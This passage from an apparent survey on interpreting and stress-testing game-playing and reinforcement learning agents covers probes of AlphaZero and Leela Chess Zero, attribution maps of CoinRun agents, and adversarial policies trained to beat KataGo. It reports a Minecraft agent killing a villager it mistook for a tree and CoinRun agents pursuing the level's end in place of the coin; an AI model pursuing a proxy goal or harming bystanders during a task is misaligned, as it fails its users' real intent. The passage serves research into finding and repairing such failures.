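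The probes predicted some concepts with close to zero accuracy, particularly those about pawns, though the penalty on the weights may partly explain this. Some errors were informative. In all 12 of the worst cases where a probe rated White's position too highly, White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search plays exchanges out to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to account for them.

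A list of human concepts can't reveal anything that isn't on it, so the researchers also broke each layer's activity into 36 recurring patterns without using any concepts, which gave 720 patterns in all. Some patterns in early layers were easy to interpret, such as a count of the opposing pieces that can move to each square. Most patterns in later layers, closest to the choice of move, remain unexplained. They may represent ideas that human players don't have, or the method may have divided the activity badly.

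McGrath and colleagues warn that even an accurate probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept, and that their results don't show that the network uses the concept. The usual remedy is to change the concept and see whether the output changes, but chess concepts are hard to change without changing something else. If a queen is shielding its king, for example, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Researchers can edit the network's activity directly instead, but this may put the network into a state that no real position would produce.

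### Concepts missing from human games

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack. They first compared the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity on the same number from human games. In layer 19, the activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, although the positions themselves were about equally varied. This measure is rough, but it suggested that the network contained such concepts.

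They then took positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each position, the search supplies a line of play that AlphaZero chose and others that it rejected. The researchers looked for a direction v in the network's activity that separates the two:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

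Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activity at step t of the chosen and rejected lines, respectively. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in v limits the concept to a few units. For concepts that AlphaZero's plan avoids, the researchers reversed the inequality. As a check, they used a similar method to find familiar human concepts, and amplifying the direction for a concept made AlphaZero's moves more typical of it. Unlike a probe, this test shows that the information can affect the output.

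Most of the new directions were of no use, so two filters followed:

- **Teachability.** The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one in positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the directions typical of AlphaZero's games than from those typical of human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

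About 17 in every 1,000 candidate concepts pass both tests. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions built around these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in examples, and tried again. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards. In one position, most players would continue an attack by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

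The grandmasters' results support Olah's hope that people could learn a superhuman system's alien concepts with effort, but only for the concepts they saw. Schut and colleagues report that these often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional principles, so they are less alien than they might have been. The teachability filter had already removed anything that another network couldn't learn from a small set of examples, so the study could not have shown that some concepts are beyond people. The 97.6 per cent doesn't measure how much is beyond them either, because many of the discarded candidates may have been familiar ideas or quirks of a single position.

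Four players is also a small sample, and since each was compared with their own earlier attempts, practice may explain part of the gain. The players learned to predict AlphaZero's moves in certain positions, which is possible without knowing how the network arrives at them.

### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Researchers have more direct evidence about the computation from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of its network with 109 million weights. A slightly smaller version, playing without search, reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, far above most amateurs but clearly below the best human players.

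The network is a transformer with 15 layers, and it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, 24 *attention heads* move information between squares. This layout led Jenner and colleagues to hypothesise that if the network works out a future move, it may store information about that move in the activations for the square where the piece will land.

They tested this on puzzles with a single winning move. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept those that Leela solved confidently and a much smaller network did not, provided the opponent's best reply was fairly obvious. That left 22,500, or 2.5 per cent.

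The researchers' main test is *activation patching*. They alter a position slightly, for instance by adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer works but the smaller network's output hardly changes. They run Leela on both positions and record its activity. They then rerun Leela on the original position, replacing the activity for one square in one layer with the activity from the altered position. If Leela's confidence in the winning move drops, the choice depends on information carried by that square in that layer.

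The landing square of the player's next move, the one after the opponent's reply, mattered unusually often. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The altered square and the landing square of the first move were bound to matter. Among the remaining squares, patching the most influential one in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

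One attention head in layer 12 often carries this information back to the landing square of the first move. A single number controls how much it carries between those two squares. Setting that number to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together. A probe predicted the landing square of the player's next move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

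The patching and zeroing experiments show that the network uses the information, which the AlphaZero probes could not show. But the filtering left an unusual set of puzzles. In 83 per cent of them, up from 47 per cent before filtering, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally weaker in the other 17 per cent. Jenner and colleagues don't claim to know what algorithm the network runs or how often it looks ahead in ordinary play.

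*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer puzzles and found weaker traces of the player's third and fourth moves. It also tested 609 puzzles in which the network did not clearly favour either of two good lines. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made the network favour the other, so it seems to process more than one line at a time. The size of these effects depended heavily on the pattern of squares involved and on whether the line ended in checkmate.

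The result was different for the opponent's replies. Probes could predict the square where a reply would land, but patching that square had no significant direct effect when it differed from the other moves' squares. The test found no sign that the network used this information directly. Cruz concludes that these experiments can't settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

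### Solutions that appear and then disappear

Jenner and colleagues kept only the puzzles that Leela solved, so they did not study its failures. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) did so in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They fed the activity of each layer straight into the output stage, skipping the later layers, to find the top-ranked move at that layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. Using filters like those of the earlier study, they collected 8,648 of these puzzles, which they called *forgotten puzzles*, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

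The network's look-ahead still worked on the forgotten puzzles. Patching, zeroing and probing gave similar results to those on solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead. In 97.0 per cent, the network's own estimate of the winner favoured the position after the correct move.

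A faulty training objective could have produced this, so Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the same positions. On average, it devoted 93.1 per cent of its visits to the winning move. The training target would therefore have favoured that move if these positions had come up, which they probably never did. The fault is in the policy, and it looks more like misgeneralisation than a shortfall on the training games, because caution is usually sound in ordinary play and the network carries it over to rare positions where caution gives up the win.

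To test whether caution was the cause, the researchers calculated a change in activity that makes the output give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. Applying this change at the second-to-last layer recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it added 519 correct solutions and lost 129.

The same change solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to override. Puzzles tend to reward aggression, so making the network bolder helps with many kinds of puzzle. The experiment is good evidence that caution makes Leela miss wins, but weaker evidence that caution suppresses solutions the network has already found. Sandmann and colleagues don't describe the mechanism that would suppress them.

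The result is encouraging but limited evidence for the second claim. The failures could be found without looking inside the network, since each puzzle comes with its answer. Looking inside revealed a probable common cause of thousands of these mistakes and suggested a partial repair. It also exposed a risk in relying on mechanistic accounts. An auditor who found the look-ahead, and confirmed by patching that it affects the output, might conclude that the network will play any checkmate it can foresee, but about a fifth of the forgotten puzzles are mates in two.

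### Ladders in Go

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) describes a similar partial reading of Leela Zero, an open-source Go program. The researchers studied how it handles the *ladder*, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it at every move. The chase normally works unless a stone further along the diagonal helps the group escape, so the right move can depend on a stone on the far side of the board. The researchers identified a very small set of network components causally responsible for the program's judgement of ladders.

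The network also uses the top edge of the board to store information about the probability of passing, and checkerboard patterns to store information about who is winning. Players would understand both quantities but would not think to look for them there, which illustrates Filan's point that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to find. The ladder is only one technique, and the write-up does not explain how the network counts a group's free points. Weakness at this counting has led to some defeats of superhuman Go programs.

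### Capability, size or effort

Researchers have explained much less of these networks than of the Sokoban network, where they labelled most of the channels. In Leela Chess Zero, Jenner and colleagues found that 78 of the 360 attention heads follow the moves of a particular piece, but those heads probably do other things too. The best-tested mechanism is a single head, and researchers have shown its effect mainly on a narrow class of puzzles.

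This difference should not be attributed to capability, because Leela's network also has about 85 times as many weights as the Sokoban network, uses a different architecture and plays a more complicated game. It has also had less of the hand labelling that the Sokoban account required. Cruz's experiments took two days on one consumer graphics card, so computing power was not the obstacle.

The AlphaZero study contains a fairer comparison, because McGrath and colleagues applied the same probes to weaker and stronger versions of one network, with the same size, architecture, game and effort. The version from step 64,000 won 82.3 per cent of its games against the one from step 32,000 in sharp, tactical openings, and its concepts were easier to read. Over that stretch, the trend was the opposite of what we would expect from the first claim, and it matched the rising part of Olah's curve. There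 was at least one exception, Stockfish's measure of material imbalance, which became harder to read in the later layers after about 100,000 steps.

However, the probes measure how much human chess knowledge a network contains, which is only one part of understanding how it chooses a move. An untrained network contains none, but there is also little in it to explain. The probe for Stockfish's evaluation stopped improving at about step 128,000, with more than 85 per cent of training still to come, so it doesn't show whether what the network learned later was harder to understand. A better test would be to give the same researchers equal time with an early and a late version of one network, and compare how well their explanations of each version predicted its mistakes.

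## Attribution maps: failures found and failures missed

Making an attribution map takes much less work than the Sokoban and chess studies did. Researchers can compute one for almost any network that takes images as input, without first knowing how the network stores information. Michaud and colleagues used such maps to study learned reward functions, and others have used them to look for faults in policies and value functions.

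### Gradients and blurs

The simplest map uses the gradient. For each pixel x_i of a picture x, the computer works out how fast an output f would change if that pixel changed slightly:

$$s_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The output might be the agent's value estimate or its preference for one action. Gradients are quick to compute, but Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) found in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that the resulting maps were usually poor. They think this is because changing a realistic picture along the gradient tends to produce one the game would never show.

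They blurred small patches of the picture instead and recorded how the network reacted:

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + B \odot M, \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(I) - u(I') \rVert^2$$

I is the original picture and B is a blurred copy. The mask M is strongest at one chosen point and fades around it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. u is the set of scores the network gives the actions just before converting them to probabilities. If two actions score 2 and 0, and blurring the ball changes the scores to 1 and 1, then S is 1 at that point. If blurring empty background does not change the scores, S is 0. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at points five pixels apart and drew a second map for the value estimate in the same way.

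The researchers planted a fault in some agents to test whether these maps could expose it. They trained agents to copy an expert's moves in three Atari games, and added a few pixels at the top of the screen that showed the expert's most likely move. For control agents, those pixels had random values. Both groups played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching. The maps clearly distinguished the two groups in all three games, because the agents with the shortcut depended on the hint pixels. This is a good result for the maps, although a tester who already suspected the shortcut could have found it without them, by scrambling the pixels and seeing the score fall.

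The maps also helped with a fault that nobody had planted. In Ms Pac-Man, several partly trained agents responded to the corridors but not to the ghosts, which they failed to avoid. This led Greydanus and colleagues to check the reward, and they found that the agent received zero when a ghost caught it. Getting caught still meant losing the chance to earn more points, so the best policy for this reward would avoid ghosts. The fault therefore looks like imperfect optimisation, made worse by a reward that gave the agent little to learn from. The poor scores had already shown that something was wrong, and the maps suggested what it was. The researchers did not test a repair.

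### Reading an agent that plays CoinRun

A pixel map shows where an agent is sensitive, but not what it has detected there. In 2020 Jacob Hilton and four colleagues, including Chris Olah, tried to show both by mapping a hidden layer. Their agent played CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps from left to right through randomly generated levels, past saws, enemies and lava, to reach a coin at the end. They trained the agent with PPO for about two billion steps. It had no memory and chose each move from a single 64 by 64 pixel image, with two small shaded squares in the corner to show its speed. The only reward was for collecting the coin, so the value function estimated the chance of finishing the level, slightly discounted for time.

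The researchers used a method called *integrated gradients*. If a is the activity of the hidden layer and F is the rest of the computation, from that layer to the value estimate, then the attribution is

$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

The method scales the layer's activity from zero to its actual level in ten steps and averages the gradient over them. For example, a unit might have an activity of 2 in a network whose value estimate rises one-for-one with that activity until the activity reaches 1, then stays flat. The gradient at 2 is zero, so an ordinary gradient map would show that the unit doesn't matter. The averaged gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the activity of 2 gives 1, the unit's full contribution. The contributions of all the units add up to the value estimate minus what it would be if the whole layer had zero activity.

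The layer had 32 channels, too many to show at once. Hilton's team collected attributions from a few thousand game pictures and used non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard technique, to reduce the channels to a few features that accounted for most of the pattern. They gave each feature a colour and drew it over the game picture wherever it raised or lowered the value estimate. To label a feature, they looked at the pictures that activated it most strongly. Some features seemed to detect coins, others saws, and others enemies moving left.

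The agent failed about one level in 200. The researchers stepped through some of the failures with these maps and could usually work out what had gone wrong. In one, an enemy passed in front of a saw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far right, and by the time the saw reappeared, the agent could no longer avoid it. In another, the platform where the agent was about to land moved out of view. In a third, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy.

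The first two failures come largely from the agent's lack of memory. The policy sees one picture at a time, so no amount of training would let it remember a hidden saw. That is a fault in the design, not the optimisation. Bad luck also contributed, because the agent picks its moves at random according to the probabilities it assigns them. The team chose these examples by hand, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the failures had each cause.

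The maps also revealed false detections. The researchers searched for moments when events turned out much better or worse than the value function had predicted. At one such moment, the value estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin. At another, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the network misidentified the crouching agent as a saw. These errors were too brief to change the agent's behaviour, and scores alone would not have revealed them.

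### Editing the agent's weights

Up to this point the evidence consisted of pictures and interpretations. Hilton's team then tested the labels by ablation. Each feature corresponds to a direction v in the layer's activity. They changed the weights of the next layer so that it received only what was left after removing that direction:

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

In this formula, I is the identity matrix, which leaves activity unchanged. If the label "saw" is right, the edited agent should run into saws and otherwise play as before. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, broken down by what it hit.

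| Agent | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Unedited, with invisible saws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits had the effects expected from the labels. Failures caused by enemies moving right also rose after the second edit, which makes sense because enemies can turn round. But the agent with the saw feature removed hit saws only about 40 per cent as often as an agent that couldn't see them at all. Repeating the edit could raise this only to about 50 per cent without harming other skills. The network must also detect saws in some way that the maps didn't show.

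### The diversity hypothesis

The readable features were all in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which locates objects, and the arrangement of objects is almost the only thing CoinRun randomises. The game draws its colours and shapes from a small fixed set, and the earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorised combinations of colours. The rules never change, and the later layers contained mixtures that the researchers found hard to decipher.

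This led them to the *diversity hypothesis*, that features at a given level of abstraction tend to be interpretable if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. An agent that sees many game levels needs features that work in all of them, such as a detector for saws, whereas one that sees only a few can memorise them using features that a person may not recognise. The team was more confident in the "only if" half, because diversity can't produce a feature that the task doesn't need.

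To test the hypothesis, they varied the number of training levels across seven values and trained two agents at each. Two researchers rated eight features of each agent without being told how many levels it had seen. The raters judged whether each feature kept picking out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. In the table below, the second and third columns are averages over the two agents, and the last column gives the range and average of the four sets of ratings.

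| Training levels | Training levels completed (%) | New levels completed (%) | Features rated interpretable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97 | 63.0 | 4 to 53, average 20 |
| 300 | 99.84 | 67.3 | 6 to 23, average 13 |
| 1,000 | 99.69 | 74.2 | 10 to 21, average 14 |
| 3,000 | 99.56 | 90.1 | 24 to 45, average 35 |
| 10,000 | 99.43 | 97.5 | 54 to 90, average 68 |
| 30,000 | 99.53 | 98.8 | 75 to 90, average 85 |
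| 100,000 | 99.47 | 99.3 | 70 to 96, average 84 |

The agents trained on 100 levels scored best in training and worst on new levels. In one of them, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how long was left, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects. Inspecting this agent could have warned a developer who saw only the training score that it might do badly on new levels, but testing it on a handful of new levels would also have shown this.

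This is one of the few direct comparisons available for the first claim. The agents had the same design and played the same game, and the same people judged them with the same tools. The agents that coped best with new levels were the easiest to interpret, which is the opposite of what Michaud and colleagues expected. But skill and breadth of training rose together, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent improves for another reason, such as having a larger network. The agents also improved between 100 and 1,000 training levels without becoming easier to interpret. The ratings measure how many features match familiar objects, and don't show whether people can predict where the agent will fail.

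Hilton's team was also cautious, calling the figures mainly illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven. The raters could sometimes guess the number of levels from how smooth the value graph was. They found the work tedious and stopped once the trend seemed clear, which may have biased the result. One of the team's experiments also counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. The team tried to generate pictures that strongly activate a given unit, a technique that works well on image classifiers, but got only featureless clouds of colour. If visual diversity were all that was missing, retraining the agent with randomly generated graphics for the objects should have helped, but it made no noticeable difference.

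### The coin moves

In Hilton's maps of ordinary levels, the coin raised the value estimate, as expected if the agent was pursuing coins. Langosco and colleagues tested this explanation by training PPO agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end, then moving it. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Shah and colleagues got the same result. Langosco's team also ran the published agent from the 2020 study on the changed levels, and it too ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it.

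Such an agent still picks up many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard *CoinRun* agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a crude policy that only moved and jumped to the right. They attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles, and they saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. They were promoting their own method, but this comparison doesn't depend on it. Langosco and colleagues compared their agents with one that couldn't see the coin and found that theirs missed the coin slightly less often, so the coin's presence may have had a small influence.

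The maps did not reveal this because the coin and the wall always appeared together in training. A map shows what affects the output in the pictures it is given, and in those pictures the agent could have been using the coin, the wall or both. Hilton's team had noticed the overlap and used it to explain why some features affected the value estimate in the wrong direction. If seeing the end of a level ought to raise the estimate by 2 per cent, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with much the same result. Other hints were that the false coin was next to a wall and that the coin feature also responded to the corner square that turns white when the agent runs right at full speed.

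A second reason is that most of the maps described the value function, which the agent doesn't consult when it acts. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the policy and the value function had learned different substitutes for the coin, with the policy learning to move right and the value function learning to expect reward at a particular place. Even a perfect map of the value function would therefore not have shown what the policy was doing.

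Langosco's team then used Hilton's tools on levels where the coin had been moved, and found that the coin generally no longer raised the value estimate. One feature had seemed to detect coins on ordinary levels, but on the changed levels none seemed to detect them independently of their surroundings. Several features had coins among their strongest examples, but together with saws or coloured ground. The team called this inconclusive. They got a clearer result by following the value estimate through one episode, in which it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall than when the coin came into view.

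Hilton replied that the agent was certainly best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he questioned parts of the reanalysis. The published agent had trained on one version of CoinRun and Langosco's team had tested it on a slightly different one, so the images were less familiar to the agent than the team realised. The team had also used the changed levels both to choose the features and to measure their effects. The original coin feature might still have had some effect, but one too weak for the method to select it. If its effect had fallen, either the network was detecting coins less well or the value function was giving them less weight, and Hilton suggested ways to tell which.

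Hilton's last point was that a feature's label can mislead, because researchers choose it from the pictures that activate the feature most strongly, and those are extreme cases. For example, a feature might add 1 for a platform and 0.2 for a coin. The highest score, 1.2, goes to pictures with both, so every top example contains a coin. A researcher might well label the feature "coin", even though in ordinary play it would respond mostly to platforms. Hilton thought something similar had happened in his own study, where all the top examples of one feature contained saws but the feature often responded to platforms without saws.

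In the editing experiment, Hilton's team removed the features for saws and for enemies moving left, but didn't report removing the one for coins. Removing it could have shown whether the policy needed to see the coin, because an agent that runs to the end regardless would probably have kept finishing ordinary levels without it.

More varied training corrected the failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2 per cent of training levels, the agents went for the coin much more often. Shah and colleagues spread the coin over the last fifth of each training level, and the agent then found it wherever it was placed. This fits the diversity hypothesis in one respect, because the original levels varied in layout but never in where the coin was, so training did not require a coin detector that worked everywhere. The failure also shows a limit of the ratings, because features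 can look interpretable in a network whose policy pursues the wrong goal.

### A villager under a tree

In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) looked for failures in VPT, a much larger agent with 250 million parameters. VPT plays Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and making tools. It first learned from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then through reinforcement learning that rewarded progress towards a diamond pickaxe. It starts nearly every episode by chopping down a tree.

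The researchers placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves, where a tree trunk would be, and used invisible barriers to keep the villager still. In roughly 30 per cent of episodes the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 blows. In one run it then opened its inventory, which was empty, as it normally does after chopping wood. Jucys and colleagues call this misgeneralisation, but it could equally be a recognition error, with the agent still pursuing wood and mistaking the villager for a trunk.

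The researchers found this failure by testing a guess, not by using an attribution map. They knew that image networks often rely on incidental features, so they guessed that the agent might confuse a villager with a tree trunk. They first tried villagers standing under trees in ordinary villages. The agent sometimes attacked, but the villagers ran away, so the researchers built the artificial scene.

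The researchers also drew gradient maps, which passed two standard checks of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. With a real tree and the villager in view, the maps showed slightly more weight on the real tree, so someone who saw only those maps would have had little reason to worry about the villager. One possible clue was that the agent seemed, from a distance, to respond to foliage more than to trunks. A picture of activity in the network's fifth layer also showed no clear boundary between the villager and the leaves, but the researchers made it from a scene they already knew to be a problem.

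Ablation didn't explain the mistake either. Jucys and colleagues recorded an episode in which the agent attacked the villager, then switched off 8,192 outputs of the network's attention heads, one at a time, for every frame. Switching off a single output changed the probability of attacking only when that probability wasn't already close to 0 or 100 per cent. Confident mistakes may therefore be the hardest to trace this way, although switching off several parts together might work better.

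The researchers also tried to repair the agent by letting it attack only when its probability of attacking was above 99 per cent. The agent then left the villager alone, but later got stuck trying to dig through grass. All of these results come from one trained network, and they caution that a copy trained from a different random start might treat the villager differently.

### How often claims from maps survive a test

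Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used attribution maps of reinforcement learning agents. In 11 of the 90 papers they read, they found a total of 46 claims that relied on such maps. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further evidence, which in one case was just more maps from other runs of the game. Some of the claims would have been hard to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

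Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations they had formed by watching attribution maps of agents they had trained. They used versions of Atari games in which they could move objects without making the picture look unnatural.

The first concerned Breakout, where good players knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around above it. The tunnel is bright on the maps, and people had inferred that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became dimmer when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle too did not restore the original pattern, so the brightness depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence. However, they measured only the maps and did not test where the agent aimed. An agent that always tunnels in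 the same place could have learned to aim only at that tunnel.

The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the score display was often as bright on the maps as the player. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or made it count down. The agent's returns fell by different amounts, usually because it died earlier, but the score stayed about as bright on the maps. The maps correctly showed that the display mattered, but they did not show how the agent used it or how badly the agent would play when it changed.

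In the third, enemies near the player in Amidar seemed brighter on the map than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. But distance and brightness were almost unrelated over 1,000 frames, and moving the enemies closer or further away made no real difference either.

Three tests in two games are too few to estimate how often such claims fail in general, but they show that plausible explanations can come from maps that don't support them. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments. Hilton's team did roughly this for saws but failed to do it for coins.

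### Whether explanations help people

A map that misleads an expert might still help an ordinary user judge an agent. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two agents playing Breakout, one of which used the hint pixels. The share of students who correctly said that the other agent had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5 per cent without maps to 58.1 per cent with them. This was an easy case because the hint pixels were a visible patch unrelated to the game. The students also watched the plain videos before the ones with maps, so some of the improvement may have come from watching twice.

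Results are weaker when people have to understand or predict an agent with no planted fault. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, divided 124 non-experts into four groups that watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw attribution maps, another saw bars showing what kinds of reward the agent expected from each action, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports that people predicted a Pac-Man agent's moves no better with maps showing the importance of each object than with plain screenshots.

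The choice of which moments to show may matter more than the attribution map laid over them. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which attribution maps added nothing to a selection of important game states. *GANterfactual-RL*'s own method shows people an altered picture in which the agent would have acted differently. This helped participants work out which strategy an agent was following, but it didn't help them choose the right agent for a task. They were also dissatisfied with the explanations that had helped them, so users' opinion of an explanation is a poor measure of how much it helps them.

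The more recent *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) compared behaviour directly, without maps. Participants corrected an agent on a grid with coloured balls and lava, then judged whether its updated policy was better than the old one. People tend to assume that their feedback has helped. They judged updates more accurately when they saw the two policies side by side on the board where their scores differed most, and the benefit was greatest when the update had made the agent worse. But to pick that board, the researchers had to score both policies with the true reward, which designers may not have in practice.

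## Finding failures without understanding the network

The misplaced cheese, the villager under a tree and the wrong drawer all exposed failures without anyone examining a network's internals, but only because someone had guessed what to look for. A computer can also search for failures automatically. If the search is good enough, developers could find failures, and perhaps train them away, without understanding how the network works. The best evidence for this comes from Go, where an automated search found a way to beat programs that are far stronger than any person.

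### Training an opponent against a fixed agent

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, has the same basic design as AlphaZero and also learned through *self-play*, meaning it played games against itself. Players measure how much it searches in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

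Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second agent, the *adversary*, to beat KataGo. They had the two play each other and updated only the adversary. When the adversary searches ahead, it uses a copy of KataGo's network to choose KataGo's moves. The researchers could therefore query that network on any position, but they did not use its weights.

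An adversary with random weights would lose every game to a champion and learn little. So the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo, moved it on to stronger versions as it began to win, and then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

An adversary's win rate gives a lower bound on an agent's *exploitability*, which is how much the best possible opponent gains over the result of perfect play. If the players take each colour equally often, perfect players win half their games, so

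$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\nu}\, P(\nu \text{ beats } \pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Nobody can compute the maximum for Go, but an adversary that wins 97 per cent of its games against KataGo shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47. An idealised form of self-play provably ends with an exploitability of zero, and KataGo's reward essentially matched its designers' goal of winning. Its high exploitability is therefore an unusually clear case of imperfect optimisation, provided we measure the shortfall against the worst-case opponent rather than a typical one.

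The first adversary exploited the scoring rules that KataGo trained on. Under those rules, the game ends when both players pass, and a player gets no points for territory that still has enemy stones in it, even hopeless ones. The adversary left a few such stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without removing them. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. Another adversary, trained against the patched program, found a much more serious weakness.

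### A ring of stones

The second adversary places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, joining its own stones into a closed ring. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. Someone who had played Go for a few months might see the danger in time. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

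| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 |

With 4,096 search visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search corrects some of its mistakes. In ten decisive positions where KataGo had made a mistake with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

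The adversary ranked at about beginner level on a public Go server and lost to one of the researchers, a novice. It therefore beats KataGo by exploiting a flaw rather than by playing better Go. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

People can use the same flaw. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program run by someone else. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since beaten several other top programs in this way.

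KataGo looks much stronger in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against it with two extra stones for himself. According to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin chose that handicap because people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He lost the first game and won the other two, and The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) says he concentrated on territory in the last one. The match shows how little can be learned about a program's worst case from its strength against good players, though it does not show whether the ring would still have worked.

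### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training it on the positions it gets wrong, starting 0.08 per cent of the self-play games from positions with rings. Within months the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

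*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was training on many more ring positions, which later versions of KataGo had done. The second was nine rounds of alternating training, in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, and the adversary then trained against the new KataGo. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly combine information from distant parts of the board, whereas KataGo's convolutional network works mainly from small neighbourhoods. The table shows how new or retrained adversaries did against each defence.

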